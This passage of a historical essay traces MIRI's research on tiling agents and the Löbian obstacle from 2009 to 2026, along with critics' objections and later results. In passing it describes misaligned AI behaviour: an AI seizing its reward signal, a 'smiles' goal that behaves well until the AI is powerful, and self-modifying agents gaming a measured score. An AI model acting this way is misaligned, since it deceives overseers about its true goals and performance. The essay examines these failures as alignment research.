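In his filmed answer, Muehlhauser talked mostly about journals. Earlier that year he had urged SIAI to publish in them, but he changed his mind after moving to the Bay Area. A journal could take between four months and two years to publish a paper, and the author would spend dozens of hours on revisions after the important thinking was done. Reviewers also tended to dislike anything that sounded strange. Muehlhauser preferred the approach of the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Tim Gowers posted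 an unsolved problem on his blog and 27 people wrote 800 comments on it. After 37 days Gowers was confident they had solved it. Muehlhauser said SIAI had already done something similar, though more slowly, with decision theory on Less Wrong.

These objections to journals are reasonable, but Yudkowsky could have described the obstacle on a blog, as he had done with decision theory. Even with a two-year delay, a paper submitted to a journal at the end of 2009 would have appeared in 2011. Muehlhauser's other remarks are more informative. He estimated that SIAI had 30 to 40 papers "just waiting to be written", with the conceptual work done but nobody free to write them. He said he talked almost non-stop inside the institute about the need to publish its research. He was also preparing *Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, which he considered the only one of his current papers that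 might count as significant research progress. Eighteen months later, the tiling paper appeared as the second publication in a series with nearly the same name.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that the institute could do the work. He told Tallinn in 2011 that he saw few of the technical credentials or accomplishments he would expect. He suggested that if SIAI had unique insights into AI, it should be able to turn some of them into useful products along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software. Tallinn compared this to demanding that a cure for a terminal disease also have some other use. He vouched for the staff's intelligence, but said that he had limited knowledge of their research output and that their most important contribution so far was pointing out the problem.

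A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, wrote that SIAI had, or had once had, several traits he associated with ineffective organisations. He complained that it seemed to spend most of its time on things other than developing AI or theory, and that it published little for the size of its staff. Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed with the complaints about past organisational competence. One sign of the problem, noted by one of Muehlhauser's critics, was that SIAI had not even released statistics to support its claims about its rationality camps. These could hardly have helped anyone build an AI, so secrecy was no excuse. Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as director, later took the same view. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, he wrote that "the old SIAI definitely made some obvious mistakes" and referred readers to Karnofsky. He planned to engage more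 with academia.

### What changed with the workshops

At the beginning of 2013 Muehlhauser shifted his focus from strategy to technical research. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said the institute had spent most of its history on strategy, community building and teaching rationality, which other organisations were now doing. He expected technical work to attract more capable people and more attention from academics. Yudkowsky said the main tactic was now research workshops. He still had little hope of handing safety results to somebody else's AI project at the last minute, and he wanted the workshops to gather people who would do the research themselves.

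The tiling draft came out seven months after the first of the two workshops that refined it. It was about 20,000 words long, so writing it was itself a sizeable job. A year earlier, one commenter had thought MIRI was stalling and spending its funds on popular books and Harry Potter fan fiction, which Yudkowsky was also writing. The commenter was now impressed that MIRI was "finally publishing technical research".

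Outsiders contributed quickly once they knew what the problem was. After a talk by Yudkowsky, Fallenstein found a second way around the obstacle using a familiar trick. This is evidence against the idea that the problem was too hard for more people to have helped. According to the paper's credits, its core came from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, which is evidence against the harshest version of the critics' view, that there had been no real research to publish. But the outsiders may not deserve all the credit for the quick progress, because by then the institute had also changed its director and priorities, and Yudkowsky had long since finished the Sequences.

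Yudkowsky published his decision theory work on Less Wrong before he published the Löbian obstacle. He had resisted at first, saying that it would take a long series of posts to explain. Wei Dai recalled in the 2011 thread that the discussions made significant progress and created a pool of interested people, some of whom became SIAI research associates. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, thought that the results were tenuous and had mainly clarified what remained to be done. Since the posts did attract people to work on decision theory, SIAI might have found collaborators on the Löbian obstacle sooner if Yudkowsky had posted that problem in 2009 too.

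Writing up the research continued to slow publication after the workshops began. In October 2013, four months after the tiling draft, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky and the others that his next task was to get several unsolved problems written up quickly, and that he might post the first version on Facebook.

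## Was it the right problem?

Yudkowsky announced the tiling draft in June 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, where he also explained why an AI might need proofs. He wanted to keep the risk of disaster from building up each time the AI rewrote itself, as it would if testing left every rewrite with its own small chance of a fatal mistake. He was not seeking a feeling of absolute safety. A long series of proofs can keep the risk from building up because they all rest on the same axioms. If there is a 1 percent chance that the axioms are false, the risk is still 1 percent after a billion rewrites. Yudkowsky thought this was feasible because an AI's early rewrites would take place on a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the outside world. He had in mind only certain rewrites, such as changes to the code that represents the AI's goals.

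Yudkowsky defended the paper's unrealistic agents by comparing them to a chess program with unlimited computing power, which could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end. Such a program is very different from Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. But he argued that someone who cannot even describe it is confused about chess and has no hope of writing a practical program. He admitted that self-modification might not work the same way. Practical chess programs search part of the same tree of moves as the perfect one, but nobody has yet shown a similar connection between the paper's agents and an AI that someone could run.

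Yudkowsky also argued for starting work on a vague question with a definite model, because researchers can then check whether a proof works and, if it doesn't, say what is missing. His example was AIXI. Once Hutter had defined it, Yudkowsky could state his complaints precisely, for instance that AIXI would seize control of its own reward signal. He hoped readers would criticize tiling agents in the same way, and said that a list of five key properties those agents lacked would make the whole effort worthwhile.

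Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote in the paper that they did not expect the Löbian obstacle to block AI. In the comments, Yudkowsky also conceded that working on the obstacle might not bring Friendly AI any closer, since whoever builds an AI might resolve it as a side effect of something else.

### One model among ten billion

Jonah Sinick, a Less Wrong contributor, asked why this model of a self-modifying AI deserved more attention than any other. He said one could also model such an AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its strategy according to which games it wins. He would not expect a paper on keeping China's GDP from falling to make AI safer, and he didn't expect the tiling paper to do so either. He argued that MIRI had to show that its model was not one of, say, 10¹⁰ equally likely ones. Otherwise, he thought, Yudkowsky would do more good by teaching rationality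 and building a community, and researchers could wait until they knew what advanced AI would look like.

Yudkowsky replied that he would be interested in a paper about an economy that builds another economy while preserving the prices of whatever people value for its own sake, which would be a new angle on the same question. He also refused to justify the research by multiplying a tiny chance of success by enormous stakes, so his case depends on the chance being reasonably large.

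Löb's theorem is relevant to more than one model of AI, which somewhat weakens Sinick's argument. It affects any agent that reasons in a consistent formal system containing arithmetic and wants to trust a successor's proofs in the same system. But it may not matter to an AI that never uses proofs to decide whether to trust a successor, and many of Sinick's 10¹⁰ models could be like that.

### Learning, and people who predict themselves

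Jacob Steinhardt, then a computer science graduate student at Stanford, thought MIRI's general picture of AI was mostly reasonable. He objected to treating self-modification as a separate subject, because all learning changes the learner, so ordinary AI programs modify themselves constantly. Yudkowsky later answered that learning within fixed algorithms is different from changing the code, which can warp the system permanently.

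The distinction is hard to make precise. Commenters on the tiling draft tried to explain why a calculator, which changes its memory at every key press, is not self-modifying. This was difficult partly because a program with fixed rules can simulate one whose rules change. Another commenter thought the important question was whether an agent can examine how new evidence will change its beliefs and conclude that it will make better decisions as a result. On this view, the problem extends to ordinary learning, but only in agents that reason about their own future.

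Steinhardt also pointed out that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without having solved the Löbian obstacle. Christiano replied that the problem was still interesting, since nobody had a formal account of how an agent can think its decisions are good because its beliefs are accurate. A participant in MIRI's April 2013 workshop asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain making billions of small changes to itself to become superintelligent. The participant expected the emulation either to lose its original values or to stop early, because ordinary human judgment could not make it confident enough in each change. No human has faced that test, which weakens Steinhardt's example.

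His more technical objection came from program verification. Programmers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, even though no method can decide every question about every program. An AI could likewise choose rewrites that are easy to check. For example, it could sort the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list every move between groups that the new program might cause. That list would be finite, so checking it would be straightforward.

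The workshop participant answered that the obstacle has nothing to do with such undecidable questions. It arises even for a trivial rewrite if the new program will act on its own proofs, because the old program has to trust those proofs in advance. Steinhardt's method avoids this if the AI can list everything its successor might do. Making such a list gets harder when the successor is smarter than its builder and can rewrite itself again.

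Steinhardt suggested statistics as another way to keep risk from building up. Suppose an AI's level of danger runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means catastrophe. If the level starts at 0.01 and at every step is expected to stay the same or fall, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most 1 percent, however many steps there are. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale. The AI could still take a risk if, for instance, it expected to learn something that would reduce later risks by as much.

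This shows that proofs are not the only possible way to meet Yudkowsky's requirement, but finding a real measure of danger that behaves this way is difficult. The workshop participant thought Steinhardt had mostly restated the problem, and Yudkowsky did not see where the initial statistical guarantees would come from. Steinhardt accepted that it was partly a restatement, but thought it would lead researchers to different methods.

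### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with Steinhardt, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements. Steinhardt drafted it, Yudkowsky stated his positions in his own words, and everyone approved the result, so it is good evidence of what each side thought.

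When Steinhardt suggested that Yudkowsky did not trust any statistical guarantee, Yudkowsky replied that he trusted them to hold exactly as stated, according to the transcript on Open Philanthropy's website. If 1,000 independent draws from a barrel had gone well, he would accept that the next draw from the same barrel had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. But once an AI becomes superintelligent, the draws no longer come from the same barrel, because the AI has options that nobody could test before.

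Yudkowsky's example was an AI that makes people happy because its real goal is to make them smile. It behaves well until it is powerful enough to fill the world with artificial smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because an AI with such a crude goal seemed badly designed to them, and because any AI has to cope with a changing world to be capable. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understands the difference between smiles and happiness, and that its programmers are mistaken because they inferred its goal from its past behaviour.

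Yudkowsky thought goals were more fragile than beliefs because "reality bites back" against a false belief. An AI that thinks things fall upwards will soon notice that something is wrong, but an AI with a slightly altered goal will pursue it successfully. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would misunderstand the world and fail before they could do much harm. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that an AI could work without being safe.

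Earlier in the conversation, Amodei had asked whether the complexity of a general AI was a reason to try harder for formal proofs or to give up on them and think statistically. Yudkowsky wanted proofs about how the AI reasons, not about the outside world, which he considered a poor fit for logic. One example was a proof that the AI's next version will still revise its beliefs roughly as probability theory requires, though he then said that even this was probably too much to prove. Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers combine proofs, tests and backup hardware. Steinhardt thought space was an unusually easy environment because there is so little in it.

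The two sides were closer than the contrast between proof and statistics suggests. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put a learned vision system into a Friendly AI, as long as it made no decisions about policy. He wanted something like proof only for the part that controls self-modification. Steinhardt doubted that capable systems have such a part, and said that no single part of the brain makes its decisions.

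He also thought that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. This has held up well, since developers built the leading AI systems of 2026 mainly by statistical training, and those systems have no small logical core for Yudkowsky's proofs to protect. It is less clear that this resolves Yudkowsky's worry about goals, because statistical training still leaves developers judging their systems largely by how they behave.

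Karnofsky expected that if the hardest problems turned out to matter, researchers would solve them more easily later, with help from better AI tools. Yudkowsky feared that by then there might not be enough time, and that tools powerful enough to help might not be safe.

### Probabilities about probabilities

Christiano's main result from the November 2012 workshop offered a possible way around a limit of logic. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that no consistent language of the usual kind can define truth for its own sentences, because "this sentence is false" could then be expressed in it. Christiano found that a system can come very close if it assigns probabilities to its sentences instead. He wrote up the result with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, which they released as a draft in June 2013.

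Their rule is that if the system gives a sentence a probability strictly between two numbers a and b, it assigns probability 1 to the claim that this probability lies between a and b. A sentence G might mean "the system gives G a probability below 0.5".

1. If G's probability were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that. But that is what G means, so G's probability would have to be 1.
2. If it were above 0.5, the system would be certain of that too. G would then be false, and its probability would have to be 0.
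3. The only remaining possibility is exactly 0.5. The system knows that G's probability is between 0.499 and 0.501, but cannot tell whether it is just under 0.5.

The theorem shows that probabilities of this kind exist for a whole language at once. It does not provide a practical way to calculate them or a rule for choosing actions, so it does not show that an agent can trust its successors.

Steinhardt thought the result was interesting but that MIRI had oversold it. Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had exaggerated its significance, and said his own work was plausibly but not obviously a significant contribution. Muehlhauser said that he cited the result because it was among the most important from the first workshops, and that he could not yet tell whether it was a breakthrough in logic.

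### Trusting successors after 2013

MIRI also tried to turn the logical approach into working software. One project aimed to add a form of self-trust to HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. In a 2016 reply to reviewers, published on Open Philanthropy's website, MIRI reported that the work had been "slow going" because of rough edges in HOL. One reviewer had called the project high-risk and high-reward, and said it was hard to predict how far the methods could go in practice.

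Other researchers worked on probability. Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Benja Fallenstein developed reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let an agent look ahead to the result of any calculation, including its own. This shows that an agent can have consistent beliefs about agents like itself. But Demski pointed out in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) that it is easy to trust a successor if you can foresee everything it will do. Reflective oracles therefore do not satisfy the Vingean principle.

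In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published "Logical Induction", which is about reasoners that have not had time to work everything out. They treated the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. They required that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the system keeps pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 20 cents for digits it has no time to calculate. About one in ten of these tickets will pay out, so a trader can make money by selling them. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents.

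Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, and that its beliefs about its own beliefs become accurate. MIRI counted this as serious progress on two or perhaps three of its main open problems. The result settles how a reasoner with limited time can hold sensible beliefs about mathematics and itself in the long run. But the algorithm's early beliefs can be almost anything, and it has no way of making decisions. Demski mentioned a limited tiling result, which he hoped to improve, for agents based on logical induction.

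By then Demski had lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thought it was better to prove that a system as a whole has certain safety properties than to make the system prove that each action is safe. He considered tiling perhaps the best-motivated approach to theoretical AI safety, but he knew of no one else who still worked on it. He suspected that time was part of the reason, because tiling results were a long way from giving useful advice about real systems.

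The logical version still gets occasional attention. *Working through a small tiling result*, a post from 2025, revives a suggestion a Less Wrong user made 13 years earlier. An agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, rather than proving directly that its successor is safe. This avoids the step from "there is a proof" to "it is true", which Löb's theorem blocks. The post suggests that basic tiling is possible this way, but warns that the method is brittle.

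### What *Understanding Trust* proves

Demski and colleagues proved three theorems in 2025 about agents that maximise expected payoff. Their work starts from updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should do whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An ordinary agent refuses once it sees heads, so before the flip it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent pays without needing to rewrite itself.

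The first theorem is about an agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. It assumes that the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. So for any plan that includes self-modification, there is an equally good plan that produces the same behaviour without it, and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is short, but it covers only an agent that never has to trust a later decision, because it makes all its decisions in advance.

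The second theorem is about an agent that chooses each response separately and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a button twice, with no memory of the first press, and earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other press is red, it will press red and may earn only $5. The theorem rules out such failures by assumption, which Demski and colleagues considered unsatisfying because the agent's trust in itself comes directly from that assumption.

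The third theorem gives the agent reasons for its trust. Suppose it could reprogram itself today to press green tomorrow.

1. Reprogramming itself is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so and then pressing green anyway.
2. That cannot be worth more than the best available combination of an action today and a press tomorrow.
3. The agent believes that if its own method of choosing picks tomorrow's press, it will do at least as well as that best combination.
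4. The agent knows that it will use this method tomorrow, so it can leave the decision until then.

This partly satisfies the Vingean principle, because the agent doesn't need to know which button it will press. But each self-modification can change only one response and cannot cause further modifications. The agent must also expect its separate choices to fit together. The third step is a particularly strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compared it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and called it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They described all three proofs as sketches.

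The theorems show that, under these conditions, an agent has no reason to abandon its way of making decisions. They do not rule out changes the agent is indifferent to, and they apply whether its goals are good or bad.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the third step. If the agent's estimate falls short by ε, the advantage it sees in modifying itself is at most ε. The paper then gives conditions under which a learning agent's average error shrinks to zero. But the average can shrink to zero while serious errors continue, if they become rare enough, as when an agent errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Yudkowsky's 2013 argument was about rewrites where a single error could be fatal, so this result does not provide the guarantee he wanted.

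### The problem in 2026

By 2026 AI agents were writing code and proposing changes to their own components, often with an automatic check to decide which changes to accept. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no such check can accept every improvement and nothing else. They construct a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check approves it and well if the check rejects it. Adding randomness to the check does not help, and neither does requiring it to find just one improvement among the proposals.

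This is a different problem from the Löbian obstacle, and in one way less serious. A check can still be perfectly reliable if it is cautious enough to turn down some good changes, as Steinhardt had proposed. Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantees hold again if the check runs a limited number of proposals for a limited time and evaluates them only on what happens in that time. But an agent can then go through a series of changes that each raise its measured score and lower its true performance, which supports Yudkowsky's doubts about testing.

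*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Löbian obstacle as unresolved and Christiano's probabilities as a partial workaround. Its proposed systems rely on approximate trust in a successor over a limited period instead of a full proof. The paper concludes that the obstacle limits self-improvement but does not prevent it, consistent with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's original disclaimer.

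A post from June 2026, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, links to the 2013 announcement. It concerns AI systems that keep learning after release, and so takes up Steinhardt's point that learning is a form of self-modification. It briefly mentions tiling agents and logical induction as past work on whether an agent's values remain stable, and suggests that more theory might be valuable. Most of its proposals are practical, such as storing what a system learns as readable text and making sure people can undo changes.

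One proposed experiment is close to an empirical test of tiling. Researchers would give a language model a written set of principles and let it revise them, then give the revised principles to a fresh copy of the model, repeating this until a copy made no changes. This could show whether the principles stop changing in a particular model, but not whether a much more capable successor would keep them, because the successor would be a different system from the copies tested.
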